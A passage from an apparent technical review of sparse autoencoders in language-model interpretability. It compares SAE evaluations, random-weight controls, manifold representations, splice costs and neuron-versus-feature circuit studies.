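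Chanin used the same synthetic data to test SAEBench's scores. One measures how well switching off a few entries removes a misleading association, such as the one between a profession and a gender. A perfect SAE, built from the planted features, scored lower on this test than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Another score measures how much switching off entries damages one probe but not others. At its usual setting, it had almost no correlation with how well SAEs recovered the planted features. Sparse probing, which tests how well a few entries identify a concept, followed recovery fairly closely, although SAEs of quite different quality scored near the maximum.

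Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard failure on synthetic data as a warning about real models, since the planted features really are directions and SAEs should find them easily. This is reasonable if the synthetic data is no harder than real activations in other ways, but no one knows how many features a production model has or how much they overlap. Success and rankings on synthetic data carry over less well to real models. When Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka came last instead of first. On real activations, TopK lost the clear advantage it had shown on their own synthetic data.

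### SAEs for networks that have learned nothing

Using a network with random weights as a control requires no guess about how features are arranged. If an SAE gets the same score on this network as on the trained one, the score is not evidence that the SAE has found something the trained network learned.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model wrote explanations for 100 features from each SAE, then used each explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were very similar. Reconstruction scores were often similar too.

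A random network can produce clear features because it still gives each token its own vector. The word "bank" starts from the same vector every time, and the random layers keep it distinguishable from other words. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "bank" that is easy to explain. When the researchers replaced each token's starting vector with new random noise at every occurrence, the explanation scores fell almost to chance.

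The variety of tokens that activate a feature did distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues measured this variety with entropy, which is zero if a feature is active on only one token and three bits if its activity is spread equally over eight. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in random models. Recurrence across training runs had also distinguished trained from random weights in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2.

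Other researchers had found clearer differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues reported that explanation scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one, which fits Heap and colleagues' finding that the gap was larger in small models. Researchers studying networks that play chess had also found much more meaningful features after training. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is different because rare words already carry meaning before a network processes them, whereas useful chess concepts aren't necessarily rare.

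They also point out that a random network performs a simple computation, which an SAE may describe correctly. A feature that detects "bank" correctly describes a random network and could correctly describe a trained one too. The control therefore shows that a high explanation score is not enough to validate a feature, but not that any particular feature of a production model is false.

### SAEs with random parts

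Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. One version had fixed, random decoder directions. Another had random encoder weights, so chance largely determined which texts activated each entry. In a third, the decoder directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active entries on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

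| SAE | R² | Concept detection by one entry | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 78.5% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 57.0% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 47.5% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The random baselines matched the trained SAEs on only some scores, although the researchers conclude that the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs". The trained SAE had a significantly higher R² in all 30 comparisons across layers, models and designs. It also scored significantly higher on concept detection in 21 of them and on causal editing in 20.

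Guessing scores 0.5 on concept detection. An edit that did nothing would also score about 0.5 on causal editing, because that score averages success at changing one fact with success at leaving others alone. On causal editing, the random decoder's gain over this baseline was less than a quarter of the trained SAE's, but on concept detection it was most of the trained SAE's gain. Concept detection is therefore weaker evidence of learning, probably because one of tens of thousands of entries is likely to correlate with almost any concept.

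The SAE that had to stay near its random start came closest to the trained one, with an average explanation score of 0.88 compared with 0.90. But its directions were not really random. A direction of length 1 can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. That is about 30 times the typical overlap between random directions. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such an SAE has almost no chance of closely matching a given feature, but each of its directions could still contain a large part of one. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 still allows a similarity of 0.31 with such a feature, and the SAE with that limit had an R² of 69.1% and an editing score of 0.68.

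A more worrying result is that in an ordinary, fully trained JumpReLU SAE, most decoder directions were still close to their random starting points after a tenth of training. R² had already reached 82% by then, and it ended at 86%. Good reconstruction evidently does not require the directions to move far, which may be one reason why different seeds produce different features.

Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as proof that SAEs fail. They recommend training the random versions alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each measure. The same control would be useful for atoms. If a BiJumpReLU SAE with a fixed random dictionary had a much lower R² than the trained version at the same sparsity, that would show that the atoms' directions contain something learned.

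### Concepts arranged in circles and curves

Researchers know the structure of some concepts without looking inside the model. Days of the week and months of the year each form a cycle, and Engels and colleagues found that language models represent both as circles. This is a problem for any theory in which each feature is a single direction.

Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Along the direction that points to Monday, Monday has a value of 1, while Tuesday and Sunday both have 0.62. Representing the cycle requires two perpendicular directions, which together locate every day exactly.

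Training an SAE can favor seven entries, one for each day of the week, because each activation then needs one active entry instead of two. If a quantity varies continuously around the circle, no particular number of entries is natural. An independent calculation shows what happens when evenly spaced entries each cover one arc and only one entry is active at a time.

| Entries | R² | Overlap between neighbours |
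|---|---|---|
| 4 | 82% | 0 |
| 8 | 95% | 0.71 |
| 24 | 99.4% | 0.97 |

Adding entries to the dictionary always improves the reconstruction, so the dictionary's size determines how many pieces the circle is split into. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 entries dividing a circle into arcs. (A manifold is a smooth shape such as a curve or surface.) *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports the same pattern more generally. The SAEs preserved the shapes but split them among many features, each active in one region, so only the features together represented the geometry.

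A circle divided this way could also pass a test of whether the same entries recur across runs. If two runs each placed 24 entries evenly around the circle, every entry would have a counterpart within 7.5 degrees, a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, even if the boundaries between arcs fell in different places. Comparing directions would therefore not show that the boundaries were arbitrary.

The most detailed example is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Anthropic's production model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to work out how long the current line is. The researchers can count the characters themselves and compare the correct count with the activations at every point.

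"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" reports that the model represents the character count along a curve in a few dimensions. Sparse features are each active on one section of the curve, much as a place cell in an animal's brain is active in one part of its surroundings. The model adds up token lengths to find its position on the curve, and attention heads then twist the curve to estimate the distance to the line's limit. The model arranges its estimates at right angles, so that a linear boundary separates the cases where it should break the line from those where it should not. A list of features for "about 40 characters" or "about 50 characters" would be accurate but would leave out how the attention heads twist the curve.

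Interventions supported this account. Gurnee and colleagues also found character sequences that disrupt the count, and compared them to visual illusions. But a clear shape may not capture everything the model uses. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that removing a helix that represents the character count had little effect within the normal range of line widths, although errors increased as lines got wider. Over counts from 20 to 300, an idealised helix fit the original model with an R² of only 0.18.

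### Units with several dimensions

The alternative is to let one unit have several dimensions. An activation is then

$$x = S_1 f_1 + S_2 f_2 + \dots$$

where the columns of $S_i$ are the axes of unit $i$, and $f_i$ lists its position along each axis. If every unit has one axis, this is an ordinary dictionary. A unit for weekdays would have two.

Such a unit, unlike a single direction, stays the same however one rotates its axes or divides its circle. It also preserves the order of the days, so an edit can move Monday to Thursday around the circle through Tuesday and Wednesday. Averaging the Monday and Thursday directions would instead give a point with only 22% of the normal length, close to the centre, where there is no day.

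The main drawback is that researchers have to decide how many dimensions each unit has, as they do with the recurring subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found. A single unit with as many dimensions as the activation would be trivially perfect, so larger units need a penalty. Larger units are also harder to describe. A researcher who knows that the weekday unit is active still does not know which day it represents, and a label for the unit has to explain its geometry as well as its topic.

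Studies of known shapes use real models, but they cover only concepts whose shape someone thought to look for. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* concludes that no one yet knows how common curved or multidimensional representations are.

### When a good description is not the computation

Units that describe a network's activations accurately may not be the ones the network computes with, as in the earlier example of the coloured shapes. Suppose a network sorts pictures of red eggs, blue eggs, red cubes and blue cubes by detecting colour and shape separately. A dictionary could still describe its activations accurately with one entry for each of the four kinds of object, or one for each picture in a set of twenty.

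An SAE may learn one entry for each of the four kinds for a reason besides sparsity. Real objects have other properties, such as texture, that make one kind more likely than another. If the network also represents these properties, the activations for the four kinds no longer lie in one plane. Describing them by colour and shape alone then loses information, and four entries can give a better reconstruction.

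Dividing inputs into cases can still be useful. If the network behaves similarly on all blue eggs, a safety tester can try a few of them instead of every one, much as software testers group similar inputs. Entries for single examples are also useful when the model has memorised a fact, such as a celebrity's date of birth.

Finding the actual computation is difficult even in a tiny network whose task is fully known. Researchers studied a network trained to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. They checked every possible input and concluded that one layer multiplied two quantities. They later suggested that the layer did this by approximating squares, and then found that it was approximating a trigonometric integral.

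Knowing the computation helps most in predicting how a network will handle new inputs. A researcher who knows that the sorting network detects shape separately can predict that it will recognise a green egg as an egg. Knowing only the four kinds of object gives no basis for that prediction.

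## Replacing and altering activations in the running model

Most of the tests so far examine activations without changing them. To find out whether a model uses a unit, researchers change the activation while the model is running and see what happens to its predictions.

### Splicing in a reconstruction

Splicing tests a whole dictionary at once by replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction while the model runs. Researchers measure the resulting rise in cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln p$ in nats, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A rise of 0.1 nats means that this probability typically fell by about 10%, since $e^{-0.1}$ is about 0.90.

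Many papers instead give the share of the loss that the reconstruction recovers. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines it as

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{splice}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the normal loss, $L_{\text{splice}}$ is the loss with the reconstruction, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when zeros replace the activation. A score of 1 means no damage, 0 means the reconstruction is no better than zeros, and a negative score means it is worse.

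This score can make real damage look trivial, because replacing activations with zeros removes nearly all the model's information about the text at that point. Suppose the normal loss is 2.51, the spliced loss is 2.63 and the loss with zeros is 12.5. The SAE then recovers 98.8% of the loss, although the probability of the correct token has typically fallen by 11%. OpenAI made a more informative comparison in 2024, finding that GPT-4 with a 16-million-entry SAE spliced in predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

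### Why R² is a poor guide to the damage

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 64 active entries on the middle layers of ten models. For nine of them, they measured how much worse the model's predictions became when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations. Results for seven of those nine are shown below.

| Model | R² | R² outside the main direction | Splice cost in nats |
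|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.96% | 67.0% | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 | 99.6% | 85.9% | 0.081 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.2% | 74.5% | 0.089 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 98.7% | 71.6% | 0.238 |
| Pythia 70M | 98.0% | 88.7% | 0.176 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 95.3% | 79.2% | 0.089 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93.3% | 78.3% | 0.080 |

The SAE for Qwen has an almost perfect R² but does more damage than the one for Gemma 2 9B, which has the lowest R² in the table. The reason is that a few tokens, often including the first one in a text, produce enormous values in a few coordinates. In Qwen these massive activations occur on about 2% of tokens, yet they put 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. If $w$ is that direction's share of the variance, then

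$$1-R^2 = w\,(1-R^2_{\text{main}}) + (1-w)(1-R^2_{\text{rest}})$$

The SAE reconstructs the main direction almost exactly, so the first term is close to zero. It misses 33% of the remaining variance, but that remainder is only 0.11% of the total, so the total error is about 0.04%.

Delisle and Tan then removed the main direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. For Qwen, the splice cost fell by 44% to 0.065, although R² rose only from 99.96% to 99.98%. In the other models, the splice cost fell by between 0.6% and 11%.

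The reverse can also happen, as in the earlier example where a unit with an R² of 0.01 left the output unchanged. Even R² outside the main direction does not predict the damage well. Pythia 70M has the highest value in the table, but splicing does about twice as much damage in it as in Gemma 2 2B. Comparisons between models are only suggestive, since some models may be more sensitive to errors than others.

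Researchers can also train an SAE directly to preserve the model's output. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) gave a few of the SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2* a short second round of training. The loss combines reconstruction error with the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the model's normal predictions and its predictions with the reconstruction spliced in. An SAE trained this way can lose some R² on directions that don't affect the model's predictions and more accurately represent those that do.

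Delisle and Tan also checked how much R² overstates the quality of public dictionaries. They compared the share of variance left unexplained outside the main direction with the share left unexplained overall. The ratio was typically 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2. It was only 1.02 to 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public release for seven Qwen models, had by far the highest ratio, at 98.8, but the Qwen team had filtered out activations of extreme size before training. When Delisle and Tan did the same, removing about 0.8% of activations, the ratio fell to about 1.03. The R² of a public dictionary may therefore be uninformative unless one knows which tokens it covers.

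### Structure in what the SAE misses

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that an SAE's errors are far from the random noise that researchers could treat as a small nuisance. They tried to predict each error of Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs from the original activation, using only a linear formula. On activations held out from the fitting, the formula explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length and 15% to 72% of the error vector itself, typically about half.

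The predictable part of the SAE's error could come from directions missing from its dictionary. For example, if an activation is $(a, b)$ and the SAE has a direction for $a$ but none for $b$, its error is always $(0, b)$, which is a linear function of the activation. A larger dictionary could remove this error by adding the missing direction. If the SAE instead has a direction for $b$ but a threshold discards values below 1, the error is $b$ when $b$ is below 1 and zero otherwise, and no linear formula fits it.

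As the dictionaries grew at a fixed sparsity, the linear part of the error shrank, but in the middle layers the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant. This suggests that a larger dictionary alone would not remove the nonlinear part. A more powerful method for choosing the active entries reduced the total error by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Engels and colleagues also trained separate SAEs on the two parts. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left more variance unexplained (59%, compared with 54% for the linear part), and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable.

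Both parts affect the model's output. When the researchers added one part back to the reconstruction, the loss recovered roughly in proportion to that part's size. Gurnee reported earlier in 2024 that SAE errors are more harmful than random changes of the same length. According to Engels and colleagues, later work found that this gap disappears if the random change points along the difference between two real activations. SAE errors may therefore be no more harmful than other realistic changes, but they still carry information that the model uses.

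### Ablation, steering and circuit tracing

Ablation removes a unit's contribution, usually by setting its activity to zero or to its average over many texts. If the model's behaviour changes, the unit had some effect on it.

Steering changes a unit's activity to shift the model's behaviour in a chosen way. For a learned feature, researchers usually add a multiple of its direction $d$ to the activation $h$, giving $h + \alpha d$. For a neuron, they can multiply its normal activity by a chosen number.

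In circuit tracing, researchers estimate how much each unit contributes to an output and to later units, then keep the most important units as a circuit. They test the circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the model still shows the behaviour.

A large ablation effect does not prove that a feature has a meaningful role. Suppose the activation is $100p$, where $p$ is the main direction, and the SAE builds it from two features:

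$$50(p+q) + 50(p-q) = 100p$$

The $q$ parts cancel. Ablating one feature leaves $50p - 50q$, which contains a large $q$ component that the original activation did not have. This component may cause the damage, even though neither feature is important in itself.

Delisle and Tan found a similar effect in real SAEs. They ranked features by how much damage ablating them caused in GPT-2, Qwen 2.5 7B and three Pythia models. Only 5 to 11% of the top 50 recurred in another training run, compared with 47 to 63% of the whole dictionary. In four of these models, they also tested removing only the part of each feature outside the main direction, which reproduced 88 to 100% of the damage. After they excluded features that overlapped with the main direction, 78 to 96% of the new top 50 recurred. The Gemma 2 models did not have this problem, so it matters less for the comparisons of neurons and features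 in those models.

### Features and neurons in factual recall

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, compared features with neurons by asking Gemma 2 2B and 9B to complete facts from a dataset called ParaRel. One example is "The official language of Republic of Ingushetia is", for which the answer is Russian. They ablated selected units and measured the relative fall in the probability of the correct answer:

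$$\Delta\text{Prob} = \frac{p_{\text{before}}-p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

They selected features by how active they were, and neurons by integrated gradients, which estimates each neuron's contribution to the answer. Ablating the features of the residual stream after the MLP lowered the probability by about 85%, compared with about 45% for neurons. Ablating just one of these features lowered it by about 60%, roughly three times as much as ablating one neuron.

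The features were also more selective than the neurons. Chen and colleagues chose five kinds of fact, such as employers and official languages, and recorded the activity of the associated features and neurons while varying the share of these facts in the input from 0 to 100%. The features' average activity rose steadily with the share, while the neurons were already active at 0% and their activity changed little.

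In another test, the researchers taught the models 1,500 invented private facts, such as a social security number, and then edited the MLP weights to erase them.

| Result after the edit | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to give the private fact | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Fails when the question is reworded | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Still answers unrelated questions correctly | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Relative change in perplexity, a measure of general prediction quality | 0.1 | 0.3 |

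The evidence on selectivity is more convincing than the evidence on strength. To ablate a feature, Chen and colleagues replaced the activation with an SAE reconstruction that lacked the feature, and they did not add back what the SAE had missed. The measured effect therefore includes the effect of the SAE's reconstruction error. For example, suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.8, splicing in the full reconstruction lowers it to 0.5, and removing the feature lowers it further to 0.2. $\Delta$Prob is then 75%, but half of the fall comes from the reconstruction error. Ablating a neuron introduces no such error. A control that spliced in the full reconstruction would separate the two effects, but Chen and colleagues do not describe one.

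Location also favours the features, because one feature in the residual stream can combine the contributions of many neurons. Location cannot fully explain the result, though, because features from the MLP alone still had an effect of roughly three quarters. It is unclear which SAEs produced these results. Chen and colleagues say they used Gemma Scope, whose SAEs have a JumpReLU, but their appendix lists a sigmoid activation rule and their own training settings.

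The erasure test has a similar complication, because the neuron-based edit set every output weight of each chosen neuron to zero, while the feature-based edit could select individual weights. Part of the features' advantage on unrelated questions may therefore come from the smaller size of the edits.

### A small circuit of neurons for verb agreement

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports a much better result for neurons. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B incomplete sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb should be "does", not "do". They used four sentence patterns, each with 300 pairs of sentences for finding a circuit and 40 for testing it. For each sentence, they measured the difference $m$ between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verbs before conversion to probabilities.

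To test a circuit $C$, they set all other units of the same kind to their average activity and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit of that kind ablated. Suppose the preference is 5 in the whole model, 1 with everything ablated and 4.8 with only the circuit intact. Faithfulness is then 3.8 divided by 4, or 0.95. A second score, completeness, uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and keeps everything else, so a good circuit scores close to zero.

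About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both measures, counting the same neuron at two different tokens as two units. That is a tiny number for a model with more than 450,000 neurons. Circuits made of features from Llama Scope's SAEs, which were trained on MLP outputs, had to be about the same size. Results for Gemma 2 2B and 9B were similar.

Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs because of two choices. Researchers had often used the coordinates of the MLP's output as "neurons", although the nonlinear function acts on the hidden layer inside the MLP. Switching to the hidden layer made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Replacing integrated gradients with RelP closed the remaining gap. RelP holds the nonlinear steps fixed and then calculates each unit's contribution in a single backward pass.

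These circuits do not fully explain verb agreement. The test ablates only MLP neurons, so the attention blocks still work normally and can bring information about the subject to the verb. The sentences also follow fixed patterns, which makes it easier for a small circuit to succeed.

### Do the comparisons conflict?

| | *The Knowledge Microscope* | *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* |
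|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Llama 3.1 8B, with checks on Gemma 2 |
| Task | Completing facts | Choosing a singular or plural verb |
| Main test | Remove chosen units | Keep chosen units and ablate the rest |
| Method for choosing neurons | Integrated gradients | RelP |
| SAE error | Adds to the features' measured effect | Can join the circuit as a separate unit |
| Result | Features have about 1.9 times the effect of neurons | Neurons and features need similarly small circuits |

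The studies mostly measure different things. Chen and colleagues measure how much removing each unit damages the behaviour, while the circuit study measures how few units can produce it. Suppose 200 neurons each add 0.05 to a preference of 10 for the plural verb. Removing one neuron lowers the preference by only 0.5%, but the 200 together form a small circuit that preserves it completely. A single residual-stream feature that collects their output could have a large effect on its own.

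If MLP features accounted for much more of the behaviour than neurons, circuits made of features should be smaller than circuits made of neurons, but for verb agreement they were not. This apparent conflict between the studies could come from the difference in tasks, from the performance lost to splicing in Chen and colleagues' test, or from integrated gradients selecting the wrong neurons. The circuit study compares the units more evenly, but it measures agreement, not factual recall.

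Its case study does show that single neurons can affect the model's factual answers. The researchers asked a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions for the capital of the state containing a given city. For Dallas, they traced 257 neurons and picked out 23 that had clear descriptions and fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, steering one neuron in the "say a capital" group could change the top answer from the capital to the state. The evidence for the "state" group was less convincing, because steering it did not change the top answer for Dallas.

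Running both tests on the same facts would settle the question. This would require adding the SAE's error back after each ablation, choosing neurons with RelP, and taking the neurons and SAE features from the same MLP.

### SAE features against simple baselines

Features that outperform neurons may still not be the best tool for a task. In 2025 several groups compared SAEs with simpler methods that use labelled examples or a written prompt. AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tested steering and concept detection on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Prompting worked best for steering. For detecting concepts, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

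Kantamneni and colleagues looked for conditions where SAE features might help a probe, such as scarce data, wrong labels or a change in the kind of text. Probes that used the features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes using SAE features did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in new kinds of user requests. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. This result counts against SAE features more than a loss on familiar data would, because a probe fitted to the labels has an obvious advantage on familiar data. A dictionary with a genuine unit for harmful intent should have helped most on unfamiliar requests.

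One reply is that researchers had been steering with the wrong features. Arad and colleagues argued in 2025 that a feature that detects a concept in the input may do little to produce it in the output. After they filtered out features with little effect on the output, steering worked two to three times better and came close to supervised methods.

Delisle and Tan also found that steering depends on how the features are chosen. They took five features from the 50 with the largest ablation effects and changed their activity to try to switch the model's verb between singular and plural. This never worked in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B or Qwen 2.5 7B. Excluding features that overlapped with the main direction raised success to 9%, 32% and 4%, and doubling the size of the change raised it to 49%, 73% and 47%. In Gemma 2 2B, the original selection method worked about 65% of the time. The experiment compares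 ways of choosing features, so it does not show that features steer better than prompts.

Another reply, from Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), is that the choice of task matters, because SAEs are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. A probe needs labels, so it cannot find a concept that nobody has labelled. Google DeepMind (2025) seems to have reached a similar view, since it released Gemma Scope 2 that December for uses such as auditing AI agents and debugging unexpected behaviour. McDougall and colleagues describe Gemma Scope 2 as a response to a surge of work using SAEs to study how models carry out complex behaviour.

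In an example from *Qwen-Scope*, a model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English question. The researchers ranked the features active in the answer, found one for Chinese, and suppressed it, after which the model answered only in English. The feature helped to diagnose and fix the problem, but the example does not compare suppressing it with simply telling the model to answer in English.

These results favour probes and prompts when a researcher already knows the concept and has examples of it. They do not show that neurons or atoms would work better than SAE features for discovering unknown concepts.

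### Units defined by what the model computes

An SAE describes an activation at one place in the model. A transcoder uses an encoder and a decoder to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it describes a step of the computation.

This makes circuits easier to trace. If researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder feature on another in a later layer is linear. Apart from rescaling between layers, it depends on the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder direction and the later feature's encoder direction. With a dot product of 0.5, an earlier feature with strength 2 adds 1 to the later feature's score.

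McDougall and colleagues released two extensions of the transcoder with Gemma Scope 2. A skip transcoder adds a direct linear path from input to output, so its features only need to represent the nonlinear part of the MLP's computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to the outputs of several MLPs, so the dictionary does not need a separate copy of that feature in each layer.

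In 2025, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose found transcoder features significantly easier to interpret than SAE features, and the skip version had lower reconstruction error without losing interpretability. It is less clear how much transcoders add to circuit tracing. The neuron groups for the Dallas question matched the categories Anthropic's researchers found with cross-layer transcoders in a different model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* points out that the earlier work had not run its tracing method on neurons to see what the transcoders contributed. A transcoder also makes errors, and even when it predicts an MLP's output correctly, it may use different steps than the MLP does.

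Parameter decomposition divides the model's weights instead of its activations. It writes a weight matrix as a sum,

$$W = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_n$$

and trains the components so that only a few are necessary for any one input. For a network that detects colour and shape separately, one component might detect red and another might detect circles. On a red circle, removing the components for blue and square should then leave the output unchanged. Keeping all the components gives back the original weights, so an accurate decomposition has no splice cost.

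Braun and colleagues introduced a version of this method in early 2025 and recovered known mechanisms in toy networks, including one with superposition. Later that year, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published a version that was less sensitive to training settings and worked on somewhat larger toy networks. The researchers knew which components to expect in those networks, but they would not know this for a language model, so they would need interventions like the ones above to check whether the components correspond to separate steps of the model's computation.
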